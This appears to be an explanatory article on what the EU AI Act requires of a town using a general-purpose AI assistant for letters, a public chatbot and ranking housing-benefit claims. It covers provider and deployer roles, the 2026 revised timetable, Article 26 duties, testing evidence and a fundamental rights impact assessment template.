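# Duties of public bodies that deploy general-purpose AI under the EU AI Act, and the evidence that supports a safety claim

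## The AI Act's roles and dates, and what counts as evidence of safety

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and places duties on the companies that build AI systems and the organisations that use them, including public bodies. Suppose a town has bought an AI assistant, a chat program that summarises documents and drafts text, and wants clerks in its benefits office to use it on applications for housing support. Before they start, someone at the town hall has to say whether this use is safe. The town did not build the assistant, cannot inspect its inner workings, and will probably find nothing about housing applications in the sales material. Its legal duties depend on its role, the intended use and, since July 2026, a revised timetable. The claims it can honestly make about safety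 depend on evidence, much of which other people produced for other purposes.

### From model to system to use

The product the town buys is built on a general-purpose AI model, in this case a large language model. Such a model can do many distinct tasks competently, and other firms can build it into their own products. A software company adds an interface, a search function over the customer's files and a set of standing instructions, and sells the result as an assistant. The Act's term for such a product is a general-purpose AI system. The town then connects the assistant to its own records, chooses the settings and gives it to clerks for a particular task. Things can go wrong at each step. A model that summarises well may draw on an out-of-date copy of the housing rules, and clerks may not have time to check the output of even a well-built assistant.

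The Act assigns duties by role, and Article 3 defines the roles. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the Act's full current wording. A provider is whoever develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name, whether for money or free. A deployer is a person or body that uses an AI system under its authority, other than for personal, non-professional purposes. So the company that trained the language model is the model's provider, the software company is the assistant's provider, and the town is a deployer.

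When one company makes both the model and the assistant, the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees general-purpose models, also has exclusive competence to supervise the assistant, according to the law firm Cooley. There are exceptions for fields such as policing and border control. The definition of a provider expressly includes public authorities, so a town that commissions a chatbot and launches it under the town's name may be a provider, with a much longer list of duties.

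The definition of "intended purpose" causes the most trouble for general-purpose products. It means the use that the provider intends, including the specific context and conditions of use, as the provider describes it in the instructions for use, the sales material and the technical documentation. The town has no say in it, so if the software company describes its product as an aid for office writing, that is the intended purpose, even if every clerk in the benefits office uses it to weigh up claims. The Act has a separate term, "reasonably foreseeable misuse", for use outside the intended purpose that results from predictable human behaviour. A fair example is a clerk pasting in an application and asking whether the family qualifies.

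A system's purpose matters because the Act regulates by risk, which depends mostly on use. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, distinguishes four levels of risk. The highest level covers nine prohibited practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition at work. The next covers high-risk systems, which qualify either under Annex III, a list of sensitive uses such as sifting job applications or deciding access to public benefits, or under Annex I, a list of product laws such as those on lifts and medical devices. Limited-risk systems, such as chatbots, carry transparency duties. The Act places almost no duties on the remaining systems, which are the majority. General-purpose models have their own chapter, which binds the model's provider regardless of how customers use the model. An assistant that is not high-risk when it drafts a notice about refuse collection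 can become high-risk when its purpose is to evaluate who gets housing support. Summarising applications for the clerk who decides is a borderline case.

### The timetable after July 2026

The Act applies in stages. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the dates of several stages. The regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk rules would have started to apply.

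| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Eight of the nine prohibitions; AI literacy, a duty concerning staff's understanding of AI |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose AI models; governance; most penalties |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties; enforcement against model providers; everything without a date of its own |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI systems that make non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material; machine-readable marking by generative systems already on the market before August 2026 |
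| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the uses in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for products under Annex I |
| 2 August 2030 | Final date for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

In early December 2026, the town must already avoid the prohibited practices and take measures to support its staff's AI literacy, a duty that the Omnibus softened. The company behind the model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) lists the enforcers as the AI Office, the national authorities and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who covers the EU's own institutions. A town will mostly deal with its national market surveillance authority, which enforces the rules on AI systems. Data protection law applies regardless of the Act's dates, so it also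 covers the benefits office's work before the end of 2027.

The 2 August 2030 deadline in the last row of the table applies to high-risk systems intended for public authorities, but only if the systems were on the market or in service before the high-risk rules begin to apply (Article 111(2)). Cooley gives the date without this qualification. New systems follow the ordinary dates. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, accordingly gives 2 December 2027 as the start of the duty to assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before use.

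According to recital 39 of the Omnibus, the relevant date is when the first unit of a given type and model reached the EU market. A town that signs a contract in 2028 for a product on sale since 2026 may therefore have until August 2030 to comply, as long as the design has not changed significantly. Suppliers of language-model products often replace the underlying model, so a town would be unwise to rely on meeting that condition.

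### Why the high-risk rules came late

Under the original Act, the duties for Annex III uses would have begun on 2 August 2026. The legislators delayed them by sixteen months because the technical standards, guidance and national authorities were late, and because they judged that keeping the original date would raise compliance costs more than was justified (Omnibus, recitals 2 and 40).

When a provider follows a harmonised standard whose reference the Commission has published in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that the provider meets the corresponding requirement. Without the standard, the provider has to work out for itself what, say, adequate risk management looks like, and defend the answer. The European Parliament's *AI Act*, a timeline from its research service, describes the delays in writing these standards. In May 2023 the Commission asked the European standards bodies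 CEN and CENELEC to produce the standards for high-risk AI systems by April 2025. They missed that deadline, and then the Commission's extended deadline of August 2025. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Omnibus.

Nine civil society groups, including Amnesty International and AlgorithmWatch, criticised the result in EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026). They object that people will wait longer for the safeguards the Act had promised on systems that can affect their benefits, schooling or treatment by the police. They also say Article 111(2) creates a perverse incentive, because a provider that puts its system on the market before December 2027 may avoid the full duties for as long as it leaves the design unchanged. ECNL, a centre for non-profit law that also signed the joint paper, predicts in its own *AI Omnibus* that providers will rush to do this. The nine groups argue that if guidance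 and authorities were late, the Commission should have supplied guidance and money instead of changing the law.

Two EU bodies, the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor, shared some of this worry. According to Pingen on the legal site eucrim, they accepted that implementation was in difficulty but warned that postponement could weaken the protection of fundamental rights. They invited the legislators to consider keeping the original dates for certain duties, such as transparency.

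The legislators were right that the standards did not exist. After two missed deadlines, more support in early 2026 seems unlikely to have produced them by August, although it might well have produced guidance and working authorities. The critics' point about the incentive is stronger, because it follows from the article's wording. Public bodies are a partial exception, since their older systems must comply by 2030 in any case. Even so, an assistant that a benefits office starts using in November 2027 could run for more than two and a half years before the high-risk duties apply to it.

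One standard now exists, EN 18286, which covers quality management systems for organisations that provide AI systems. CEN-CENELEC announced it in July 2026 in *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). It took legal effect on 14 October 2026, when, according to the regulatory tracker Digital Policy Alert, the Commission's decision on it appeared in the Official Journal. According to the European Parliament's timeline, the other high-risk standards were still in development that month. The Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose models. It points providers of those models to a voluntary code of practice instead, but following the code does not bring the presumption of compliance. In November 2026 the EU's ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, pressed the Commission to be more open about how the standards are developed (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around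 development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

EN 18286 is of modest use to the town. It supports compliance with Article 17, which covers how a provider of high-risk systems manages and documents its work over the product's life. A supplier that follows the standard has probably thought about how to catch and correct faults, but a quality management certificate doesn't show how often the assistant garbles a housing application.

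### The parts of a safety claim

A usable safety claim states that a system keeps a particular harm below the level the town will tolerate, and it specifies the system's version, its use, the people affected, and the period covered. Without these details, a claim such as "the assistant is safe" is too vague to test. In a hypothetical example, the benefits office claims that when clerks use the assistant to summarise housing applications, in its March 2028 version and settings, it causes them to overlook a decisive fact in fewer than 1 in 200 cases during the first six months. This limit applies both to applicants overall and to those writing in a second language.

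The harm in this example falls under safety as the Act frames it, even though nobody is physically injured. Article 1 lists health, safety and fundamental rights together as things to protect. The definition of a "serious incident" covers deaths, damage to property and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. A family that loses housing support because a summary left out a disabled child may have suffered a harm of that last kind. A safety case that dealt only with data leaks and offensive language would miss it.

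If a supplier changes the model behind an assistant without changing the product's name, results from March describe a product that the clerks no longer use. Naming the version guards against this common mistake. The people affected need their own entry because an average can hide poor results for a small group. An assistant that does well on most applications may do badly on those in halting German, and if such applications are rare, the overall figure will hardly change. The period matters because housing rules and application forms change, and so do clerks' habits once they are used to the assistant.

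The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity, but gives no figure for how much risk is acceptable. The town has to choose and defend the rate of overlooked decisive facts it will tolerate, preferably after finding out how often clerks overlook them without the assistant. The chosen rate also determines how much testing the claim needs. If clerks process 600 randomly chosen applications with the assistant and overlook no decisive facts, the town can say with 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is below 1 in 200. The same result from 60 applications would only show that the rate is below 1 in 20. For the claim to hold at the same level for applicants who write in a second language, the town needs a separate sample of their applications, of the same size.

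Five kinds of evidence can bear on such a claim:

- Provider documents, such as instructions for use and test reports, describe what the supplier built and checked, usually without this town's use in view.
- Benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, allow a buyer to compare models, but they seldom contain anything like a housing application.
- Deployment-specific tests run the assistant, as the town has configured it, on the town's own kind of cases and in its own languages.
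- Pilots put it in front of real clerks and live applications for a limited time, and they do not escape the Act, whose exemption for testing before market launch leaves out tests in real-world conditions.
- Monitoring follows the system after launch and is the only source that can cover the whole period of the claim, though it finds a harm only once an applicant has suffered it.

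## What the Act requires of a public body that uses a general-purpose assistant

Suppose the town gives its AI assistant three jobs, each with different duties under the Act. The assistant drafts internal letters in the personnel department, answers residents' questions on the town's website, and ranks claims for housing support in the benefits office so that clerks deal with the most urgent first. The table shows how the Act treats each job if a software company supplies the finished assistant and the town only uses it.

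| Use | High-risk? | The town's duties under the Act |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting internal letters | No | Staff AI literacy (Article 4); no prohibited practices (Article 5) |
| Answering residents' questions | Usually not, unless the assistant assesses a resident's own entitlement | As above, plus disclosure of some published AI-written text (Article 50(4)) |
| Ranking benefit claims | Yes, with duties from 2 December 2027 | As above, plus use, oversight and monitoring (Article 26), a rights impact assessment (Article 27), registration (Article 49) and explanations to claimants (Article 86) |

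The town's position changes if it becomes the assistant's provider, which can happen without anyone at the town hall intending it.

### Duties that apply to every use

Article 4 concerns AI literacy, the knowledge people need to use AI sensibly and recognise the harm it can do. Before July 2026, the town had to take measures to ensure, as far as it could, that its staff had enough AI literacy. Under the amended text, which Osborne Clarke reproduces with the changes marked, the town has to take measures to support the development of that literacy, but it does not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level.

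Under the softer duty, the measures still have to take account of what staff already know, the context of use and the people affected. They also have to cover contractors who operate the system for the town. One general online course for everyone at the town hall would be a poor fit. A clerk in the benefits office, for instance, needs to know that an assistant may rank a badly written claim too low.

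Article 5 prohibits certain practices whatever the product, and ranking claims can come close to two of them. One is social scoring, which means classifying people over a period of time by their social behaviour or personal characteristics, where the score leads to bad treatment in an unrelated context or to treatment out of proportion to the behaviour. Ranking families by the income and housing details in their claims is far from social scoring, but moving them down because of library fines or neighbours' complaints might well count as it.

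The other prohibited practice is predicting whether someone will commit a crime based solely on a profile or an assessment of personality. This matters if the office also asks the assistant to flag likely fraudsters, since benefit fraud is often a criminal offence. The prohibition does not cover systems that support a human assessment already based on objective, verifiable facts linked to a criminal activity. Both prohibitions have applied to the town since February 2025, and the later start date for high-risk duties does not delay them.

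### Letters and chatbots

Drafting letters is not a high-risk use, because Annex III does not list it. But personnel staff who use the assistant to draft letters may later ask it which of two clerks deserves promotion, and the European Commission's overview of the Act lists AI tools for managing workers among the high-risk uses.

The relevant rules for the website are the disclosure rules in Article 50. *La Comisión publica directrices sobre las obligaciones de transparencia para los proveedores* (Piñeiro, 2026) reports that the Commission published guidelines on these rules on 20 July 2026, less than two weeks before the rules began to apply.

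The software company, as the chatbot's provider, must design it so that residents learn they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person. Residents must learn this by their first interaction at the latest, in a clear form that meets accessibility rules. The company must also make sure AI-generated text carries a machine-readable mark, unless the tool only assists with standard editing.

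Deployers have different disclosure duties. They must label deep fakes, and they must disclose that AI generated or altered any text they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. The rule for text would cover a page of AI-written guidance on housing support but not an internal letter. It probably would not cover a private reply in a chat window, which is hard to describe as published. The rule does not apply when a human has reviewed the text and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for it. So the town need not label the guidance page if an official reviews it and the town takes responsibility for it.

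Because of this division, no paragraph of Article 50 would clearly require the town, as deployer, to restore the company's notice if its web team hid it and gave the chatbot a human name. National law may require this, since Article 50(6) leaves other transparency duties in place. Either way, a public body has good reason to keep the notice visible.

Answering general questions about forms and opening hours is not high-risk. The classification is less clear when a resident enters her rent, income and number of children and asks whether she qualifies for a benefit. Annex III covers systems that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for essential benefits. The assistant's answer is not a formal decision, but a wrong "no" may stop her from applying. The town can reduce the legal doubt and the harm by configuring the assistant to pass such questions to a clerk.

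### Ranking claims

A system that ranks benefit claims by need or likely entitlement helps an authority decide who gets support and how soon. That puts it within Annex III unless the exemption in Article 6(3) applies. The exemption is for systems that pose no significant risk of harm, including by not materially influencing the outcome of decisions. The system must also meet one of four conditions: it performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of finished human work, detects departures from earlier decision patterns without replacing human judgement, or performs a preparatory task.

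The exemption for preparatory tasks never covers a system that profiles people, so it does not cover ranking families by urgency, even though a clerk still decides every claim. The Act takes its definition of profiling from the GDPR, the EU's general data protection law. Under that definition, profiling is the automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as economic situation, health or reliability. Ranking families by urgency fits this definition, unlike sorting claims by the date they arrived.

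The borderline case from the benefits office, summarising claims for the clerk who decides, has a better chance of exemption because it looks like a preparatory task. But a clerk who reads the summary instead of the file may decide differently because of what it leaves out, and then the system has materially influenced the outcome. It is also uncertain whether picking out the facts about a family's health and income counts as evaluating the family. Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) warns that the exemption could be narrower than many providers expect. A cautious benefits office would plan for the high-risk duties.

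The provider decides whether to claim the exemption. If it does, it must document its reasoning before the product goes on the market and register the product in an EU database, which the town can search. The town has no express right to see the reasoning, though it can make disclosure a condition of purchase. A market surveillance authority that doubts the classification can examine the product and require the provider to comply with the high-risk rules.

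### Who fixes the purpose of a general assistant

How a provider describes its assistant may matter as much as how a public body uses it, because the Act defines intended purpose by the provider's own materials. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), if the instructions, contract, usage policy or sales material present an assistant as broadly applicable and do not consistently exclude high-risk uses, its intended purpose includes those uses and the assistant is high-risk. This applies in particular where the high-risk use is feasible and reasonably foreseeable. A clause forbidding such uses is not enough if the provider's examples promote them, for instance if its website shows a council using the assistant to sort benefit claims.

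On a rival reading, an assistant that can do anything has no particular purpose until a deployer gives it one, so the town makes it high-risk by using it to rank claims. The best support for this is Article 25(1)(c), which covers a general-purpose system that has not been classified as high-risk and whose purpose someone else then changes, so the legislators evidently expected such systems to exist. The definition of intended purpose also includes the "specific context and conditions of use", and a slogan about helping with all office work specifies no context. The draft distinguishes intended purpose from reasonably foreseeable misuse but then treats foreseeability as a sign of what the provider intended, which is in tension with that distinction.

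The draft's position would also extend high-risk duties to routine work. Article 26 binds deployers of high-risk systems regardless of how they use them. If the assistant itself is high-risk, then on a literal reading the personnel department must keep logs and appoint trained overseers even for its internal letters, and it is hard to believe that anyone intended that.

Even so, the draft is closer to the definition, which depends on the provider's words and not the user's. It also places the burden on the company that knows how the product works, and it leaves Article 25(1)(c) with a clear function. A company that leaves high-risk uses open is responsible for them as provider. If it excludes them clearly and consistently and the town ranks claims anyway, the town has changed the purpose. Most companies will probably prefer to exclude high-risk uses. Before using the assistant on claims,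 the town should ask the company in writing whether the intended purpose covers that use, and it should keep the brochures, terms and case studies as they stood on the day of purchase.

None of this is settled. Article 6(5) set a deadline of 2 February 2026 for the guidelines, but the European Commission didn't publish a draft until 19 May. It took comments until 23 July, and no final version appears to have followed by early December 2026. Even a final version would not bind the courts, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Separate guidelines on Article 25 are planned, according to both the draft and *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, a list of the Commission's planned guidance, but they do not appear to have been published either.

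### When the town becomes a provider

The simplest way for a public body to become a provider is to build an AI system. Suppose the town's IT department connects a language model to the council's web pages through the model company's programming interface and launches the result as "Ask the Town Hall". Article 3(3) makes the town the system's provider, even though another company trained the model, because the town developed the system and put it into service under its own name. An internal tool counts as well, because "putting into service" includes supply for one's own use. As the provider of "Ask the Town Hall", the town must tell residents that they are talking to an AI system and mark the system's output. These duties apply even if the software is free and open-source, because the Act's open-source exemption does not cover systems that fall under Article 50.

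By contrast, a town that buys a finished chatbot and adds its crest has not developed the chatbot or had it developed, and the rebranding rule in Article 25 covers only high-risk systems. Many projects fall in between because a contractor spends months configuring a bought product. The Act does not say how much configuration amounts to development.

For high-risk systems, Article 25(1) adds three routes by which a deployer takes over the provider's duties:

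- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market or in service. A contract can allocate the obligations between the parties differently.
- It makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system, one that the provider's original assessment did not foresee and that affects compliance or changes the assessed purpose. Replacing the language model inside a claims-ranking product could qualify.
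- It changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk, including a general-purpose one, so that it becomes high-risk.

The last route is the most dangerous for a town with a general assistant, because it requires no technical work. A manager in the benefits office could take it by emailing clerks to paste in the week's claims and ask for a ranking. It is less clear that a single clerk doing this on their own initiative would have the same effect. That looks more like misuse than a decision by the town to change the system's purpose, but the town would struggle to call it misuse if it were a habit that managers knew about and tolerated.

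Article 16 lists twelve duties for providers of high-risk systems. The town would need a risk management system, a quality management system, technical documentation that it keeps for ten years, an EU declaration of conformity and the CE marking, which shows that a product meets EU rules. For benefit systems, the provider normally carries out the conformity assessment itself, with no outside body involved. This makes the procedure cheaper, but it also means that a CE marking on a claims-ranking product is usually not evidence of an independent test.

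The town would also depend on the software company for information. Article 25(2) requires the original provider to cooperate with the new one. Under the amended paragraph, this includes providing technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and targeted access for testing and validation. But the duty does not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. The same exclusion that makes the town a provider therefore frees the company from having to help. Article 25(4) separately requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and its component suppliers, but a company that never wanted its assistant used in a benefits office has little reason to sign one. The town would probably have to abandon the plan or buy a product made for the purpose.

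### Article 26, paragraph by paragraph

If the town buys such a product from a company that sells it for ranking benefit claims and accepts the provider's duties, the town is the deployer of a high-risk system. From 2 December 2027, Article 26 sets out most of what it must do.

Under paragraph 1, the town must take appropriate technical and organisational measures to ensure that it uses the system in accordance with the instructions for use. If the instructions limit the system to claims in German, the office needs a way to keep claims in other languages out of it. A circular to staff might be enough, though a filter would be safer.

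Paragraph 2 requires the town to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Authority means the person can depart from the ranking without justifying it to a superior each time. Support presumably includes enough time to do the work. Paragraph 3 leaves the town free to organise its own staff and resources for oversight, and its duties under other laws still apply.

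Under paragraph 4, the town must ensure that input data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's intended purpose, to the extent that it controls the data. The town decides which forms and records reach the system, so this duty applies to it. It could breach the duty by supplying old scans with missing pages or a feed that leaves out claims made on paper.

Paragraph 5 contains the duties with the most immediate consequences. The town must monitor the system on the basis of the instructions and pass relevant information to the provider. It must also act if it has reason to consider, even without proof, that the system may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights when clerks follow the instructions. In that case it must inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay, and suspend use. If the town discovers a serious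 incident, such as the system placing disabled claimants at the bottom of the list in breach of EU equality law, it must immediately inform the provider first, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. If it cannot reach the provider, the town must follow the reporting rules that normally bind the provider.

Paragraph 6 requires the town to keep the system's automatic logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. The duty covers only logs under the town's control. If the product runs on the supplier's servers, the town may control none of them, so it should secure access in the contract. Six months may also be too short, since a dispute over a refused claim can last longer.

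Before using a high-risk system at the workplace, an employer must inform workers' representatives and the affected workers that they will be subject to it (paragraph 7). Clerks who use a system that ranks other people's claims are plainly "subject to" it if it also distributes work among them or records how often they depart from its ranking. If it only ranks claims, this is debatable, but informing the clerks takes little effort.

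Paragraph 8 bars public authorities from using a high-risk system that is not registered in the EU database. If the town finds that the provider has not registered a system, it must also inform the provider or distributor. A company that does not regard its general assistant as high-risk will not have registered it as such, so the town cannot, as an ordinary deployer, start using it to rank claims. Someone must first accept the provider's role and register the system.

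Paragraph 9 requires the town to use the provider's information when it carries out a data protection impact assessment, which the GDPR requires for processing that is likely to be high-risk. Paragraph 10 covers police searches using biometric data. Paragraph 11 requires the town to tell claimants that they are subject to the system, even if the system only helps a clerk decide. Paragraph 12 requires the town to cooperate with the authorities.

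### Registration, explanations and older systems

Under Article 49(3), even if the provider has already entered the system in the database, a public authority must register itself, select the system and register its own use before that use begins. The same applies to anyone acting on the authority's behalf, so a town cannot avoid registration by hiring a contractor to rank its claims. Systems for policing, migration and border control are registered in a section of the database that the public cannot see.

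Claimants can also demand an explanation under Article 86. This right applies when a deployer bases a decision on output from an Annex III system, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and the person affected considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then clearly explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only to the extent that other EU law does not already provide it.

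The town has to give this explanation itself, so before buying the system it should check that it can. "The system ranked your claim 412th" would not meet the standard. The clerk needs to know which facts affected the ranking and how the ranking affected the decision. This is difficult with a language model, because a model asked for its reasons will produce a plausible account whether or not that account describes what determined the output. The town could explain its decisions more easily if the system scored each claim on criteria that the office had written down.

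Article 111(2) sets a 2030 deadline for providers and deployers of older high-risk systems intended for public authorities. A general office assistant does not clearly fall into that category. A company that markets its assistant to town halls can hardly deny that it intends public authorities to use it, but the intention is less clear if it sells the same product to everyone without mentioning the public sector. A town that bought an assistant for letters in 2026 might also lose the 2030 deadline if its benefits office started ranking claims with it in 2028. By changing the purpose, the town would arguably have put a new high-risk system into service, and the ordinary rules would apply at once.

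### Supervision and fines

The town will normally answer to its national market surveillance authority, even when the assistant's maker answers to the AI Office. The AI Office's exclusive competence under Article 75(1) covers deployers only if they are also the provider or belong to the same undertaking as the provider. A national authority that suspects a fault in the product can ask the AI Office to look into it, and the AI Office has up to four months to say whether it will use its powers. Two authorities could therefore investigate a serious problem, one examining how the town uses the system and the other how the company built it.

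National bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can also obtain documents about Annex III systems through the market surveillance authority. If the documents are not enough to establish whether someone has infringed fundamental rights, these bodies can ask the authority to organise a technical test of the system. Any person or organisation with grounds to suspect an infringement can complain to the authority, so a tenants' association could start the process.

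Under Article 99(8), each member state decides whether and how far its public authorities can be fined. Where national law allows fines, the maximum is €15 million for breaches of Article 26 or the transparency duties, and €35 million for prohibited practices. Alternative ceilings based on turnover apply to undertakings. The Act sets no EU-wide maximum for breaches of Article 4, so penalties for neglecting staff AI literacy depend on national rules. The European Data Protection Supervisor can fine the EU's own institutions up to €1.5 million for prohibited practices and €750,000 for other breaches.

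A country that exempts its public bodies from fines must still provide effective penalties, which may include warnings and non-monetary measures. Regulators can also order corrective action or have a system taken out of use. For a benefits office that has reorganised its work around a ranking system, such an order could be more damaging than a fine.

### Does the Act require the town to test?

Article 26 does not expressly require a deployer to test a system before using it. A town could read the instructions, train its overseers, check that its data are complete, set up logging, register the use and inform everyone concerned, and still start using the system without trying it on any past claims. The European Commission's *Article 26*, an official page with the text and a short non-binding summary, lists instructions, oversight, monitoring, input data, logs and notifications among the deployer's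 duties, but does not list testing.

The omission of a duty on deployers to run their own trials seems deliberate, because the Act explicitly requires providers to test. Under Article 9, the provider of a high-risk system must test it before it goes on the market or into service, against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the intended purpose. Article 4a(2) supports the same reading. It allows deployers, under strict conditions, to process sensitive personal data such as ethnicity or health to detect bias, but states that this permission does not oblige them to look for it.

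Still, some of the duties in Article 26 are hard to fulfil without testing. Most directly, if the provider's instructions tell customers to validate the system on local cases before launch, paragraph 1 makes this a legal duty. Providers have a reason to include such advice, since they cannot test in every town, and a buyer could insist that they include it.

The monitoring duty also leads to measurement. The instructions for a high-risk system must state the level of accuracy that the provider has tested and that users can expect. Suppose they state that 95 per cent of urgent claims appear in the top tenth of the ranking. To monitor the system against that figure, the town has to check how many of the lower-ranked claims were urgent, rather than only watch for complaints. This amounts to testing the system on live cases.

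Such a check can easily fail to show that a system performs worse than stated. If a public body receives 1,000 claims a month, of which 50 are urgent, a system that performs as stated will leave two or three urgent claims among the 900 outside the top tenth. A system that misses twice as many will leave five. A clerk who rereads a random 90 of those 900 claims will find none of the five in about six of every ten months. A trial on several hundred past claims that staff have already identified as urgent would reveal the difference far sooner, without leaving any family waiting.

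The other duties support a more modest inference. To know whether its input data are sufficiently representative, the town has to compare its claims with those the provider designed the system for, but this comparison doesn't check the output. Competent overseers need to know where the system tends to fail. They can learn some of this from documents, but they would learn more from local trials. The town must suspend use once it has "reason to consider" that there is a risk. A body that avoids looking for risks may never have such a reason, but it would then have trouble showing that it had monitored the system.

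On balance, Article 26 requires the deployer of a high-risk system to check its performance in use, and requires a trial before launch only where the instructions call for one. A court might require more for a system that affects people's livelihoods, but little in the wording supports that. Article 27 requires the town to consider specific risks of harm before first use, but it does not expressly require testing either. For the letters and the ordinary chatbot, the Act imposes no testing duty on the town as deployer. The town could therefore launch an untested chatbot without breaching any deployer duty in the Act, even if the chatbot then gave thousands of residents wrong answers about deadlines.

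A town that becomes the provider of a high-risk system must meet Article 9 in full. It must choose its metrics and thresholds, then test the system against them before launch. The benefits office's claim about overlooked facts already has this form, with a limit of 1 in 200 cases. A deployer that sets such a limit in advance and tests against it voluntarily does what the Act requires of providers.

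## The fundamental rights impact assessment and its 2026 draft template

From 2 December 2027, Article 27 of the AI Act requires a public body to complete a fundamental rights impact assessment before it starts using a high-risk system, though it can often start without testing the system. The assessment is a written account of how the body will use the system, whom that use could harm and what the body will do if harm occurs. It covers the rights in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, such as non-discrimination, data protection, the rights of the child, and social and housing assistance.

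### Who must carry it out, and when

The duty covers public bodies and private organisations that provide public services. Recital 96 mentions education, healthcare, social services, housing and the administration of justice, so a charity that allocates social housing could need its own assessment. Article 27 also covers banks and insurers that use AI to judge people's creditworthiness, or to assess risks and set prices in life and health insurance.

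Article 27 applies to the uses listed in Annex III, except critical infrastructure such as water supply and road traffic. It does not cover the products in Annex I, so a public hospital does not need this assessment for a system that is high-risk only because it is part of a medical device.

Ranking benefit claims is the only one of the town assistant's three jobs that clearly requires an assessment. Summarising claims is the borderline case and would also require one unless the Article 6(3) exemption applies. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA, 2025) wants authorities to apply this exemption clearly and narrowly and to monitor how companies use it.

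The town must finish the assessment before it first uses the system. Article 27 sets no interval for later reviews, but the town must update the information if it considers that any of the six required elements has changed or is out of date. Good reasons to update would include a new language model behind the ranking, or a rise in claims from people who have just arrived in the country. The article does not specify whether the town must send the authority the updated version, though it would be prudent to do so.

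### The six elements

The table lists the six elements in Article 27(1), with invented entries for a town that has bought a system built to rank housing-support claims.

| Element | Poor entry | Good entry |
|---|---|---|
| (a) The process in which the town will use the system | "The benefits office uses AI to work more efficiently." | "Each night the system ranks new housing-support claims by urgency. Clerks start at the top and decide every claim themselves. The system can read the claim form and its attachments, but no e-mail, tax data or earlier claims." |
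| (b) Period and frequency of use | "Ongoing." | "Every working night for twelve months from 1 March 2028, about 1,000 claims a month." |
| (c) People and groups likely to be affected | "Residents." | "Households that claim housing support, including their children. We consider separately claimants who write in a second language, claimants whose disability makes forms difficult, and people who claim on paper." |
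| (d) Specific risks of harm to them | "Possible bias. Risk: low." | "The system may rank a family facing eviction too low because the claim is in halting German. The family could lose its home before a clerk reads the claim. The provider reports accuracy only for fluent German, so we do not know how often this happens." |
| (e) Human oversight, according to the instructions for use | "A human is always in the loop." | "As the instructions require, two senior clerks reread a random 25 low-ranked claims each week. They have four hours a week for this and can move any claim up without asking a superior." |
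| (f) Measures if a harm occurs, including governance and complaints | "Claimants can complain through the usual channels." | "Anyone with an eviction notice can have a clerk read the claim within two working days, whatever its rank. If the weekly checks find two urgent claims in a month, the head of the office switches the ranking off and clerks work by date of arrival." |

A good entry for (a) states what the system can read as well as what it does. Kumar spoke with privacy, security and compliance teams and reports in *The FRIA is coming* that they could usually describe the model, the vendor and the intended use, but were much less certain what the system could access once it was connected to their other systems. In a benefits office, a system with access to old correspondence might rank a claim lower because the claimant once had a long dispute with the town about parking.

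The frequency of use matters because it determines how many families a given error rate affects. At 1,000 claims a month, a system that misplaces 1 claim in 200 misplaces 60 a year.

For (c), the article requires the assessment to list the groups likely to be affected "in the specific context". A company that sells the same product in twelve countries cannot supply this list, because it does not know who lives in the town. If the town leaves a group off the list, it will probably never check how the system treats that group.

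Entry (d) is central to the assessment. The article requires the town to name specific risks, so "possible bias" is not enough. The town must also take account of the information the provider has to supply under Article 13, including the accuracy the provider has tested and the known circumstances in which the system may cause harm. In the good entry, the town uses that information to find a gap, and states that nobody knows the error rate for the group most at risk. The town may stop there, because Article 27(1) does not require it to estimate how likely or how severe a harm would be.

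The poor entry for (e) could be true of almost any office, even one where a clerk approves the whole list each morning without looking at it. An outsider can check the good entry because it states how many claims and hours are involved and what power the clerks have.

Complaints are a weak safeguard against a bad ranking because a family near the bottom of the list sees only that the office has not answered yet, and families near the top also wait in a busy month. The good entry for (f) therefore offers a route that does not depend on claimants knowing their rank.

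### Borrowing from other assessments

In "similar cases", the town may rely on an earlier rights assessment or on an existing impact assessment by the provider. The article does not define similarity or limit the earlier assessments to the town's own, so on a plain reading the town can rely on a neighbouring town's assessment.

That can go wrong even if both towns use the same product with the same settings. Suppose the neighbour's clerks read every claim within two days. A low rank there delays a family's claim by a day at most, so the neighbour may reasonably call the risk minor. In a town with a six-week backlog, the same error could lead to the family losing its home. The provider's assessment has a similar limit. It may describe well how the system fails, but the provider cannot know the local backlog, the overseers' working hours or the complaints procedure, and it has a commercial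 interest in finding that the risks are small.

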